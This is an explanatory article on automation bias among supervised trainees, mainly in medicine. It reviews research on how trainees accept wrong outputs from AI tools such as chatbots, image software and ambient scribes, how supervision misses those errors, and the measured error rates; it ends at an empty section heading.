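# Automation Bias in Supervised Professional Training

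## What does automation bias mean when a trainee works under supervision?

Supervised training is the stage at which people learn a profession by doing its work under a qualified supervisor, such as an attending physician on a hospital ward, a clinical supervisor in psychotherapy, or a mentor teacher in a school. The supervisor is responsible for both the work and what the trainee learns from it. The term is unrelated to supervised learning, the machine-learning method in which engineers fit a model to labelled examples. Trainees in all these fields now use AI tools, most visibly large language models (LLMs), which learn from huge amounts of text and produce fluent written answers. Some of those answers are wrong, and trainees may not notice because they are still acquiring the knowledge needed to recognize the errors.

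Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself. It leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a wrong output, as when a resident (a doctor in specialty training) orders a drug because the software recommended it, although the patient's chart lists an allergy to it. An omission error is missing something because the system did not flag it, as when the resident overlooks a fracture that the image-reading software left unmarked. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* applies the same distinction to psychologists who follow wrong AI advice despite having clinical information that contradicts it, or who fail to act because no prompt appeared.

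Automation complacency, a closely related problem, is poor monitoring of an automated system, especially one that is usually right. It concerns how people watch the system, while automation bias concerns what they do with its output. Researchers long treated the two as separate subjects until *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) brought them into one model. That review tied complacency to multitasking, when manual work competes with the automated task for a person's attention. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* adds that clinicians are least likely to catch errors when the system has generally been reliable, when they are doing several jobs at once and when they are near the end of a shift. Residents on call at night typically work under these conditions, and their supervisors often do during the day. A more accurate tool does not remove the problem, because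 people have less reason to look for errors as they become rarer.

### History: from the cockpit to the prescribing screen

The term comes from aviation research of the 1990s. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, who tested pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits, described automation bias as the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 undergraduates did a simplified flight task with 100 events to respond to, such as a gauge moving into the red. Half of them had an automated monitoring aid, which failed to flag six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. Skitka told them that the aid could fail and that the other instruments were always accurate, but they often didn't check it. On average, they missed 2.44 of the six events it didn't flag,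 against 0.18 for students without the aid, and followed 3.92 of its six wrong instructions. They still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses to 83.68. They also underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that it was right a little over 80% of the time, when the true figure was 94%.

Medicine met the same problem in clinical decision support, software that gives clinicians alerts and recommendations. Drawing on 74 studies from several fields, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, concluded that such systems mostly improve performance but introduce new errors that people often fail to recognise. Automated heart tracings were an early problem. *Black Box Warning* recounts a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's incorrect diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drug treatment. Lyell,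 Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, tested trainees directly by asking 120 Australian medical students in their final two years to prescribe for invented patients. Each scenario contained one dangerous prescription. Students missed it 49.1% of the time with no alerts, 8.3% with correct alerts, and 77.8% when the system failed to flag it and raised a false alarm about a safe drug instead. They left out that safe drug in 64.3% of scenarios, against 7.4% without alerts, although the researchers had told them to double-check and had built a drug reference into the system. The false alarms were seeded errors, mistakes that researchers or teachers deliberately put into automated output to test or teach error detection. The experiment tested only whether trainees accepted an error. No supervisor reviewed the prescriptions, and the researchers did not examine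 whether students went on avoiding the safe drugs.

### Losing a skill, never having it, learning it wrong

Automation bias in a pilot or a senior doctor is a concern mostly because it can affect the decision at hand. In a trainee, it can also affect the habits they are forming. *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* (Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin, 2025), a review in the New England Journal of Medicine, offers supervisors a teaching framework called DEFT-AI and popularised separate names for the ways those habits can go wrong.

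Mis-skilling is learning an AI tool's errors or biases as if they were correct practice. For example, a radiology resident might train with software that keeps labelling harmless skin folds on chest X-rays as collapsed lungs, and after some months start making the same mistake.

Never-skilling is failing to develop a skill because AI did the work through which one would have learned it. Warm, in *Deskilling and Automation Bias*, gives the example of heparin, a blood thinner whose dose needs repeated adjustment. Internal medicine residents often no longer adjust it themselves, because nurses following a protocol or AI systems do so, and they may then struggle with the unusual patient whom the protocol does not fit. (The nurse-run version shows that AI is only the newest way to take practice away from a learner.)

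Deskilling is losing a skill one already had. The standard example is colonoscopy. A Lancet essay, excerpted in Pakenham-Walsh's (2025) post to a health-information forum, cites an observational study suggesting that experienced colonoscopists became somewhat worse at finding polyps when they worked without their usual AI support.

Writers use these terms inconsistently. Warm classifies the heparin residents' case as deskilling, and *AI-induced deskilling in medicine* uses "upskilling inhibition" for something very close to never-skilling. The distinctions are worth keeping because the remedies differ. A colonoscopist whose skill has declined can practise without the AI and probably recover some of it. The heparin resident never learned the skill and needs the original training. The radiology resident is in the most difficult position, because she has to unlearn something she doesn't realise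 is wrong.

The terms also differ in how they relate to automation bias. *AI In Dental Education*, a 2026 commentary, cites a Nature Medicine article that defines mis-skilling as arising from uncritical acceptance of incorrect output, which makes automation bias the mechanism. Never-skilling can occur even when the tool is always right. *Flight rules for clinical AI* treats never-skilling and mis-skilling as the more fundamental concern for younger clinicians. This seems logically right, though the evidence is thinner than the confident vocabulary suggests. According to the news site Developments Today, the Nature Medicine article does not claim direct evidence of widespread never-skilling in medical education. Its argument is based on learning theory and early signs outside the clinic.

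Mis-skilling is hard to observe directly because it happens in someone's head. Experimenters can instead observe bias transmission, in which a person repeats an AI system's systematic error after the system is no longer available. To do this, they need to measure unaided performance, which is how well a person does a task without AI, whether or not they used AI earlier.

### What the supervisor gets to see

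Supervision should catch these problems, but how well it can depends on what the supervisor looks at. On a hospital ward, much supervision happens through case presentations. The trainee examines the patient, then gives the attending physician the history, the findings and a proposed diagnosis, and the attending questions the reasoning and settles the plan. Unless the attending also sees the patient, they have only the evidence the trainee selected with a diagnosis already in mind. Attendings also co-sign notes, taking responsibility for text from a trainee or from an ambient AI scribe (software that listens to a clinical visit and drafts the note). The signature on a well-written note doesn't show whether the attending compared it carefully with the patient or read it for ten seconds.

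Supervisors in radiology have more information to work from, because the attending re-reads the same images the resident saw. This second reading can be an independent check, meaning a review done before seeing the AI output or the trainee's conclusion. It is not independent if the attending opens the resident's draft report first.

Psychotherapy supervisors review recordings of sessions, and mentor teachers sit in on lessons. This shows them much more than a summary would, but not how the trainee prepared. If a trainee therapist got her idea of what is wrong with a client from a chatbot the evening before, her supervisor would hear only her questions to the client, which may sound sensible.

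All of this affects entrustment, the supervisor's decision about how much a trainee may do without direct oversight. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care advises hospitals to match supervision of junior clinicians to their assessed capabilities. In practice, an attending hears several good presentations and concludes that the resident can manage a night shift alone. If the resident relied on an LLM for much of the reasoning behind those presentations, the attending has assessed the resident and the software together, and may then leave the resident to work without the software.

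### One error, followed through

An AI tool's error can become part of a trainee's own practice in four steps. The tool produces a wrong output, and the trainee accepts it. The supervisor then either misses the error or fixes it without telling the trainee (a silent correction). Later, the trainee makes the same error without the AI. Anyone with a rate for each step can estimate how many errors pass through all four, but the mechanism is easier to see in a single case, such as the invented one that follows.

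A 71-year-old man with heart failure comes into hospital with both lower legs red, warm and swollen. The redness has built up over several weeks and he has no fever. A second-year resident with six other patients waiting tells an LLM that he has red, warm, swollen legs and cracked skin between the toes, but not how long the redness took to develop. The LLM diagnoses cellulitis, a bacterial skin infection, in both legs, and gives a tidy set of reasons and an antibiotic dose. But cellulitis rarely affects both legs at once, and the man has stasis dermatitis, an inflammation that builds up when blood and fluid pool in the lower legs. The resident's incomplete description is partly to blame, but she is still in training and hasn't yet learned that the slow onset matters.

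She accepts the answer. The legs look infected to her, and the explanation reads like something a senior colleague might write. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, raises the concern that fluent, assured language conveys more confidence than the output deserves, though none of the studies it covers tested this directly. If the concern is right, the answer has harmed her calibration, the match between how confident people are and how often they are right, by making her surer of herself without making her more likely to be correct.

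On the morning round she presents the case to her attending as bilateral cellulitis and gives the LLM's reasons as her own. She read them and found them convincing, so she more or less thinks they are hers and isn't trying to deceive anyone. She mentions the warmth and the broken skin but leaves out the slow onset, because nothing in the LLM's answer led her to think it was important. The attending hears a coherent argument from a resident he rates highly. He doesn't know she used an LLM, so he has no particular reason to probe.

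The attending may agree, and the man then gets several days of antibiotics that do nothing for him while the fluid stays where it is. Or the attending may see him that afternoon, look at both legs, stop the antibiotics, increase the drug that clears the fluid and amend the note. By then the resident has gone home, and she never hears about the correction. The attending has other patients to see, it would take ten minutes to explain a change that took him two to make, and by the next morning there is a new list of patients.

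Two months later she is covering nights at a smaller hospital, without the LLM. A woman arrives with both legs red and swollen. The resident quickly diagnoses cellulitis from memory. As far as she knows, an attending has already endorsed that reasoning.

The experiments of Skitka and of Lyell and colleagues concern the moment when the trainee accepted the answer, not what an attending would have done next or what the trainee would do two months later. Nguyen (2024) suggests in *ChatGPT in Medical Education* that medical students who learn to trust a chatbot may bring the habit into residency, and that teachers who accept AI output without question pass on the same attitude by example. This is an editorial argument, and Nguyen concedes that there is no direct answer yet.

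### Why the patient can be safe and the trainee worse off

In the version where the attending silently corrects the drug chart, the first patient gets the right treatment, but the resident ends up with the same false belief as if nobody had noticed. The patient's outcome depends on what the team finally does, while the resident's education depends on what she comes to believe and why. The correction may even have harmed her learning, since she will count the case among her successes.

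The opposite can also happen, with the patient worse off and the trainee better off. Suppose the attending agrees with the resident, the legs do not improve, and two days later a dermatologist makes the right diagnosis and teaches her how to tell stasis dermatitis from infection. The man has had two days of useless treatment, but the resident has learned a distinction she will probably remember for the rest of her career. No one would choose to teach this way, but a trainee can benefit more from an error that is missed and later discovered than from one that someone fixes without telling her.

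The patient's care and the resident's learning can also diverge when the LLM is right. If it had named stasis dermatitis, the man would have had good care from the first day, but the resident might still have learned nothing about how to work out the diagnosis. If that happened with a few hundred patients, the resident would never develop the skill (never-skilling), even though the ward's outcomes were excellent.

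Ordinary safety monitoring therefore tends to overlook the educational harm. A hospital that audits final diagnoses and treatments finds the corrected case and counts it as a success. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, argues that performance with assistance does not reliably indicate what someone has learned, and proposes comparing measures from everyday AI use with later tests taken without the AI. Without such a test, the harm may first become apparent when the resident treats a later patient, such as the woman at the smaller hospital, with less supervision than for the first patient.

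## Where do wrong AI outputs enter training, and how common are they?

The resident with the swollen-legs patient got her wrong answer by typing a question into an LLM. Trainees also see AI output as marks on a scan, drafted notes for visits they have just finished, and teaching material that a teacher or student has generated. AI feedback and grading are another route, with separate problems. The error rates in this section measure only the first of the four steps, in which the tool produces a wrong output, and not whether any trainee believed it.

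### Questions to a chatbot

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) measured errors in AI clinical advice using 100 cases based on real requests by primary care doctors for a specialist's advice. Physicians rated 4,249 possible actions across the cases, and an error counted as severe only if all three raters called it severe. In results from 2026, the team compared 20 LLMs with four clinical tools that look up medical sources before answering. Individual systems made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and the clinical tools did best. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, so even the weakest system was safer than no advice.

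More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, where the answer left out a test, treatment or warning that the patient needed. Omissions are hard for a trainee to catch because there is no odd statement to look up. Some of these omissions are debatable, since the automatic grader often penalised answers that implied an action without stating it. Wu and colleagues warn against reading the percentages as rates of harm in real clinics.

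Wrong advice can look careful. In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had reacted severely to an infusion of nivolumab, an immunotherapy drug, and wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and involving her oncologist and an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended going ahead with a slower infusion, protective drugs and checks every 15 minutes. Wu and colleagues present Gemini's answer as the weaker one, but a junior doctor who didn't know the guidance could easily think it was sound.

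The newest models vary widely in how accurately they answer the kind of factual questions students ask. *Benchmarking publicly accessible large language models for English-language patient-facing acute pancreatitis information* compares 24 answers from each of five models. Reviewers found factual errors in none of the answers from GPT-5.4 Thinking, one each from Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, five from Qwen3.6-Max-Preview and nine from DeepSeek-V3.2. They rated no safety risk above low. Models are less reliable when giving references. In *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information*, 18.2% to 50.0% of ChatGPT-5.2's references were invented, as were 10.0% to 58.3% of DeepSeek-V3.2's. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions.

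*Promise or Precaution* evaluated OpenEvidence, a chatbot for clinicians that draws on medical literature. Clinicians in six countries rated about 88% of its searches completely or almost entirely accurate, over 80 evaluations, though the raters were also the study's authors.

A supervisor normally sees the trainee's presentation or plan but not the LLM's output, and so cannot tell whether an omission came from the LLM or the trainee.

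### Marks on an image

Image-reading software can miss disease or flag something harmless. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older trial that tested a system for detecting retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye, in 900 people with diabetes. The system detected 87.2% of the people with retinopathy and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it.

How often a trainee would see a wrong alarm depends on how common the disease is. Suppose 100 of a clinic's 1,000 patients have retinopathy. At the rates above, the system would flag 87 of them and miss 13. It would also flag about 84 of the 900 healthy patients, so nearly half of its alarms would be wrong.

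Screening programmes often report the combined performance of the software and the radiologists. In MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening, reading with AI support caught 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% for standard reading by two radiologists, and both had a specificity of 98.5%. These figures do not measure how often the software was wrong before a radiologist looked.

Supervisors can usually see AI errors best at this entry point, because an attending who re-reads the image can often see the software's marks too and challenge a false one. A lesion the software failed to mark is harder to catch, because the attending has to find it unprompted.

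### The drafted note

An ambient AI scribe can leave out something the patient said, attribute a remark to the wrong person, or add something nobody said. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) measured all of these errors in a pilot at the University of California, Davis, reported in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*. In July and August 2024, 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes and assessed 356 of them. They scored each error from 0 (negligible risk) to 5 (serious and imminent risk of harm if uncorrected).

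| Severity score | Omissions | Hallucinations (invented content) | Accidental inclusions (real remarks misattributed or wrongly included) | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 12 | 14 | 9 | 1 |
| 2 | 17 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 1 | 28 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Notes affected, of 356 | 64 (18.0%) | 41 (11.5%) | 33 (9.3%) | 4 (1.1%) |

Nineteen notes (5.3%) contained a serious error, meaning one scored 4 or 5. One draft included an instruction for a patient to start aspirin for ankle pain, which the physician had not proposed, and another wrongly recorded that a patient had diabetes. Omissions were the most common error, but hallucinations were more often serious (9 of 41, compared with 7 of 64 omissions).

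The physicians were volunteers judging notes from their own visits, and errors they overlooked weren't counted. Any automation bias would therefore have made the scribe seem more accurate than it was. The software also dates from 2024, so these rates can't be used to describe current scribes.

Later tests are smaller or more artificial. In February 2025, Brunner, Morrissey and colleagues ran two scribes through deliberately difficult visits with actors as patients (*Ambient Scribe Technology in Simulated Patient Encounters Across Specialties*, 2026). Sixteen specialists gave the notes a mean quality score of 36.2 out of 50. They complained of invented examination findings and missing negatives (symptoms the patient denies having, which help rule out diseases). One note recorded "none" for allergies when the doctor hadn't asked about them. A neurologist objected that the software named multiple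 sclerosis outright instead of listing several possible diseases. This last error may be the most damaging for someone still learning to reason under uncertainty, even though every symptom in the note could be accurate.

AI scribes can also pass on human mistakes. In simulated visits reported in *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, one product carried 11 of 20 interpreter errors into the note and another carried 12. When the interpreter had misinterpreted the patient, the figures were 8 and 10 out of 10.

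Clinicians also write imperfect notes. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compares 18 pairs of AI and clinician notes from the same appointments. The AI notes were better organised and more thorough, and they scored higher overall (37.06 to 34.6 out of 40) but slightly lower on accuracy. A supervisor skimming for quality could well prefer the AI notes.

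The supervisor sees the note after the trainee has edited it, but usually doesn't see the first draft or the recording. Without those, an attending can't tell whether the trainee corrected several errors or never read the draft. In the Davis pilot, the vendor could supply editing data for only 960 individual notes, and physicians had left 143 (14.9%) unchanged. In *The Promise of Ambient AI Technology in Medical Education*, Shafazand, Bowers and Jayaraman (2026) propose that hospitals keep a record of edits and require a faculty co-signature on trainees' AI-drafted notes. They found no published studies of how scribes affect the early learning of documentation and clinical reasoning. One of the three is affiliated with a scribe company.

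### Teaching material written by AI

Trainees may learn errors from teaching material before they have seen patients whose cases might reveal the mistakes. Yanagita, Yokokawa and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a source of such material in *Expert assessment of ChatGPT’s ability to generate illness scripts* (2024). In July 2023, they asked it for illness scripts for 184 diseases. An illness script is a structured summary of who gets a disease, what goes wrong in the body, what signs and symptoms appear and how doctors treat it. Three physicians judged 103 scripts (56.0%) sufficient for medical students, 52 (28.3%) partly deficient and 29 (15.8%) inadequate.

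Some of GPT-4's errors were false or outdated claims. It gave the wrong route of infection for chickenpox and suggested breathing into a paper bag for hyperventilation, which doctors no longer recommend. More of the errors were vague descriptions, such as scripts on heart valve disease that mentioned a murmur without saying what kind. Scripts were most often inadequate in psychiatry (5 of 11) and for the cardiovascular system (6 of 14), while none of the 11 respiratory scripts were inadequate. The prompt limited each item to fewer than 50 characters, which probably explains some of the vagueness.

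These results are also dated, and there is little newer evidence on teaching material. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a scoping review, includes 21 sources, but only five of them tested anything. Whether a supervisor sees the raw output depends on who generated it. A lecturer who prepares a case with an LLM can check it before class, but a student who generates practice cases at home is the only person who reads them.

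### Why the rates disagree

The figures above measure different things, so they do not give a single error rate for AI in training. The unit of counting alone can change the result severalfold. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites an evaluation by Asgari and colleagues that found hallucinations in 1.47% of 12,999 sentences in LLM-written notes. If those errors fell independently, a note of 20 sentences would contain at least one about 26% of the time. Software with an error rate of 1.47% per sentence could therefore be similar in quality to software with the Davis rate of 11.5% per note.

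Error rates also depend on how researchers define an error. According to *Beyond human ears*, the hallucination rates of 1–3% that some scribe studies report depend on whether researchers count only false facts or also inconsistencies and omissions. For the illness scripts, three physicians gave a combined score out of 15. Only a 15 counted as sufficient, while 14 was partly deficient and 13 or less was inadequate. GPT-4 therefore fell short in 44% of scripts if a single lost point counts as a failure, and in 16% if it does not.

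The error rate varies by task, even within one model family. In *The Accuracy and Potential Racial and Ethnic Biases of GPT-4*, GPT-4 named the right main diagnosis in 44 of 45 written cases, much better than its illness scripts would suggest. The rate also varies with the model's configuration. In *Optimizing GPT-5 for Operation-Procedure-Code-Extraction from Operative Reports in Meningioma Surgery*, GPT-5 produced 105 and 51 hallucinations in two configurations and between two and eight in three others. Wu and colleagues found that a prompt asking for complete advice helped general LLMs but made the specialised clinical tools worse. Changing case details that should not have affected the advice lowered every model's performance.

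A teaching hospital can't assume that a published error rate applies to its own residents. Residents ask different questions, which are phrased less completely than benchmark questions are, and they may use a model that has changed since the study.

### Errors that repeat

For training, the pattern of errors matters at least as much as their number. Random errors vary from one occasion to the next, but a systematic error recurs on the same kind of case, so a trainee can learn it as if it were a rule.

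A tool that is wrong in 20 of 1,000 cases has an error rate of 2%, however the errors are distributed. If they are scattered, the trainee meets 20 unrelated mistakes among many similar cases that the tool gets right. If all 20 fall among 25 patients with redness in both legs, the trainee sees the wrong diagnosis in four out of five such patients. Researchers who study bias transmission build this kind of consistent error into their simulated AI because people can learn it.

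*Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes an AI scribe working in Dutch that turned pantoprazole, a stomach drug, into "plantenzorg", which means plant care. This looks like a random error, and it is so obvious that nobody is likely to learn it. Random errors can also be harder to spot. *OpenEvidence*, a review of the chatbot of that name, notes that the same question can get different answers on different days or accounts.

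The same review describes a systematic fault in OpenEvidence, which often assumes that users practise in the United States unless they specify otherwise. A Canadian resident could therefore learn American practice even if every statement they read was true.

*Safety in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* shows the difference more clearly, in a test of how long patients should stop taking blood thinners before certain anaesthetic injections. ChatGPT agreed with the 2025 guidelines in 64% of evaluations and Gemini in 62%. But ChatGPT's wrong times were always too short, which is the dangerous direction, while Gemini's were too short in 12% of evaluations and too cautious in 22%. ChatGPT's errors would consistently push a trainee who relied on it towards giving the injection too early, and the nearly identical accuracy scores would not reveal this.

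AI scribes also have recurring faults. In *Ambient scribe in general practice*, the software often failed to summarise the physical examination because the doctor hadn't described the findings aloud. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* lists another known fault, in which the draft keeps a statement that the patient later corrected.

Wu and colleagues' data suggest that many errors in LLM advice are also tied to particular cases. Results for different versions of the same case were strongly correlated, so a model that failed one version tended to fail the others. A supervisor can use this regularity, because a known weakness is easier to look for than a random error, but only until a model update changes it.

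### How many trainees use these tools

Most figures on use come from surveys in which trainees describe their own behaviour. The most relevant is *Health Professional Students’ Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence During Clinical Placements* (Kotzki, Massonnet Turner and colleagues, 2026), in which 204 of 388 French health students (52.6%) said in summer 2025 that they had used generative AI on placements, mainly to look things up. Use for study in general can be higher. *When AI Becomes the First Consultant* (Ortiz-Prado and Vasconez-Gonzalez, 2026) cites an Austrian survey in which 80% of 438 students had used AI for studies or assignments.

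Of the Italian neurology residents in *Education Research*, 40.7% used AI tools in clinical practice at least weekly, and about half often or always used AI instead of textbooks. AI use seems lower for simulation cases and patient notes. In *Experiences and Perceptions of Clinical and Graduate Medical Students Regarding AI*, 57% of 400 students and graduates in Syria had studied with AI, 22.5% had used AI-generated simulation cases and 11.8% had drafted patient notes with AI.

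These percentages are rough. Only 8.5% of the invited French students replied, and more than half of those who did were nursing students. AI use was reported by 2 of the 22 students who rated their readiness for AI as minimal and 22 of the 29 who rated it high, so the total is probably too high if enthusiasts were more likely to reply. It could also be too low if students hid use they thought their supervisors would dislike. Surveys can also have trouble reaching students. Xu, Speakman and colleagues (2026) approached 188 American medical schools for *Medical Student Experiences With ChatGPT*, and 14 agreed to distribute the questionnaire. None of these surveys covers trainee psychotherapists or teachers.

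Seniors help spread the tools. For *Resident resource use in clinical settings*, Aronoff and Mueller (2026) surveyed residents at the University at Buffalo in June 2025. Of the 39 who responded (8.8%), 23 used OpenEvidence daily or weekly, and eight recommended it to the medical students they helped train. Most had learned about new resources from other residents (36) or from attendings (29).

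## How readily do trainees accept a wrong AI output?

An AI tool's error can become part of a trainee's practice only if the trainee accepts it, which is the second of the four steps. Trainees make plenty of mistakes without AI, so to measure acceptance, researchers need to know what a trainee would have answered without it. Some randomly assign trainees to work with or without AI output. Others ask each trainee for an answer, show them the output and ask again. The experiments below cover only this step, and nearly all come from health care. None of the participants was training as a psychotherapist or a teacher.

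### Misleading explanations written for a trial

Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, report a randomised trial with 111 medical students who had finished their foundational courses but had not started their main clinical rotations. The students answered 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. One group of 37 got no explanation, another 37 got a correct AI-generated explanation with each question, and the last 37 got a misleading one. The misleading explanations were seeded errors. Many of them began with accurate medical facts and drew a false conclusion from them. Solan (2026), in *Study*, a trade-press account of the trial, gives these results:

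| | No explanation | Correct explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 21% | 23% | 9% |
| Mean confidence, on a three-point scale | 1.42 | 1.90 | 1.92 |
| Share of errors that were the answer promoted by the misleading explanation | 25% | 30% | 70% |

Misleading explanations reduced students' odds of answering correctly to about 0.36 times the odds in the group without explanations. Correct explanations made no significant difference. Teng and colleagues conclude that, for these students and this task, false guidance harms more than correct guidance helps.

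The students seem to have known very little about the questions. The group without explanations scored 21%, and guessing would produce a score of 20% if each question had five options, as is usual in this kind of exam. A quarter of that group's errors fell on the answer that the misleading explanations promoted, which is also what guessing would produce. The students who read misleading explanations picked that answer about 64% of the time (70% of the 91% they got wrong).

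Students followed a wrong explanation to its answer in nearly two thirds of cases, yet students given a correct explanation reached the right answer in fewer than a quarter. This gap is puzzling because students had no obvious way to tell correct explanations from wrong ones. Teng and colleagues kept the explanations similar in length and format, but the misleading ones may still have pointed more plainly to one option. It is therefore easier to believe that misleading explanations did harm than that correct ones had no benefit.

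Some misleading explanations persuaded many more students than others. On the most persuasive items, 82% of students who saw an explanation chose the answer it promoted, compared with 18% of students who saw none. On less persuasive items, the figures were 42% and 23%.

The trial also measured how well students' confidence matched their accuracy. Correct and misleading explanations each raised confidence by about half a point, including on questions students got wrong. Students given correct explanations were still more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, but those given misleading explanations were about equally confident in both, so they could no longer use their own doubts to decide which answers to look up.

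Teng and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overestimated the effect in practice, because they used explanations that were either fully correct or fully wrong, while real answers are often a mixture. The students also came from a single region, and the journal first released the paper as an unedited manuscript.

### Mistakes that a real model made

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, used errors that an LLM had made by itself. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 817 questions from a Chinese test bank, and it answered 73.4% correctly. They recruited 257 medical students in their fourth to sixth years at a teaching hospital in Hubei province. Each student answered 15 of the questions, which described a patient and offered five possible drugs. The students had averaged 61.7% on a similar test beforehand, so the AI's advice was usually worth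 taking.

For each patient, a student divided 100 points among the five drugs by how likely each was to be right. The student then saw the AI's recommendation and divided the points again. About half the students also saw the AI's reasons. All students earned more money for putting points on the right drug, which gave them a motive to be honest about their doubts.

Over 3,855 decisions, students who saw an AI recommendation with reasons put 6.3 percentage points more on the right drug when the AI was right, and 4.9 points less when it was wrong, than students who saw the same kind of recommendation without reasons. These figures measure the effect of the explanation, not of the AI as a whole. Because the AI was right about three quarters of the time, explanations helped by 3.3 points on average.

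*AI Transparency Paradox*, an undated and apparently earlier version of the paper by Khanna, Wang and colleagues, gives effects of 4.3 and 4.6 points instead. The later figures are better to use and more consistent with each other. Weighting the earlier effects by how often the AI was right gives an average gain of about 1.9 points, but the earlier version reports 3.2.

Khanna and colleagues also asked whether students trusted the AI more than it deserved. They used Bayes' rule, which gives the amount by which new evidence should change a belief. Suppose a student thinks there is a probability *p* that the recommended drug is right. The AI is right with probability *μ*, and when it is wrong it is equally likely to name any of the four wrong drugs. After seeing the recommendation, the student's belief in that drug should be:

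*pμ* / [*pμ* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *μ*)/4]

Given the AI's true accuracy of 73.4%, a student who starts out 30% confident in the AI's answer should end up about 83% confident. Students who saw explanations behaved as though the AI were 88.2% accurate when it was right and 79.2% accurate when it was wrong, which would raise the same student's confidence to about 93% and 87%. Some of this extra confidence may be reasonable when the AI is right, because a good explanation can remind a student of something she once learned, which the formula doesn't account for. The extra confidence is harder to defend when the AI is wrong.

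Some students saw the AI's advice as percentages, such as 70% for one drug and 30% for another, while others saw it name one drug. When the AI was wrong, adding an explanation lowered accuracy by 6.6 points in the percentage format and by 3.1 points in the single-drug format. The percentage format should have made students more careful, but Khanna and colleagues suggest that the explanation settled the doubt that the percentages had raised.

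Correct AI advice also improved performance in other health professions, while incorrect advice reduced it. In the radiography experiment *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, students read images before and after seeing an AI decision and a heatmap of the areas that influenced it. Their accuracy rose by 13.0 percentage points when the AI was correct and fell by 9.6 points when it was wrong. AONL's *Study offers insights on using AI in health care* summarises a patient-monitoring experiment with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Their performance improved with accurate AI predictions and dropped sharply with inaccurate ones.

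How much this matters in practice depends on how often the tool is wrong. In *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department*, inexperienced residents read children's X-rays with and without a working fracture detector. The software led them to correct 4.1% of their diagnoses and to abandon a correct diagnosis in 1.5%. They missed 129 fractures without it and 100 with it. A hospital would accept that trade-off, but the 1.5% matters for the residents' training because they had read those images correctly before deferring to the software.

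### What a change of mind can show

Trainees who use an LLM usually have a conversation with it, which gives them more chances to question an answer but also to lead the LLM into error. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) tested this with 185 second-year medical students who had not yet begun clinical placements. After a lecture on what AI can and can't do, the students ranked possible diagnoses for a case, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students, worsened for 26 and stayed the same for 94.

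The students who started with the lowest scores gained the most. Some of this gain would probably have happened without a chatbot, since low scorers have more room to improve and tend to score closer to the average on a second attempt.

Hayden and colleagues also asked the students how much the AI had influenced them. Both those who had improved and those who had got worse rated its influence higher than those whose accuracy had not changed. The students could tell that the chatbot had influenced them, but apparently not whether it had made them more or less accurate. Hayden and colleagues call this consistent with automation bias. That seems fair, although a student's score can also fall because she misunderstood a good answer from the chatbot.

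Radiology residents show a subtler effect. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), ten residents read 112 mammogram examinations, assessing each breast separately, for 2,230 readings in total. They gave each breast a BI-RADS category, which in this study ran from 1 (normal) to 5 (very likely cancer), and rated their confidence. Four weeks later they reread the same images with a commercial AI system's output.

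Residents changed the category in 9.7% of readings and their confidence in 19.2%. They changed at least one of the two in 24.3%, so in 14.6% of readings they changed only their confidence. A supervisor who looked only at the category would see no sign of the AI's influence in those readings.

Overall, the changes were for the better. Two expert radiologists had agreed on a category for every breast. When the experts had chosen category 4 or 5, residents also chose 4 or 5 in 72.0% of readings at first and in 82.3% with AI. These percentages measure agreement with the experts, not how many cancers the residents found.

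The study had no second reading without AI, so it can't show how many of these changes the AI caused. People change some of their answers whenever they look at an image again, and four weeks of further training might change a few more. But the residents saw their own first answers during the second reading, which probably discouraged changes. Nobody knows whether these influences raised or lowered the number of changes overall.

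Cîrlig and colleagues asked the residents why they made each change. They could answer that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, that they trusted the AI over their own first judgment, or that they had another reason. The question is useful for anyone training radiologists, because a resident who looks where the AI points and sees a lesion she had missed is still reading the image, while one who changes her answer because the AI disagrees is showing automation bias, even if the AI turns out to be right. In this study, she would also have been deferring to a system with less information, since the AI analysed only the flat images and the residents could also view the breast in three-dimensional slices.

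### Where the "over a third" figure comes from

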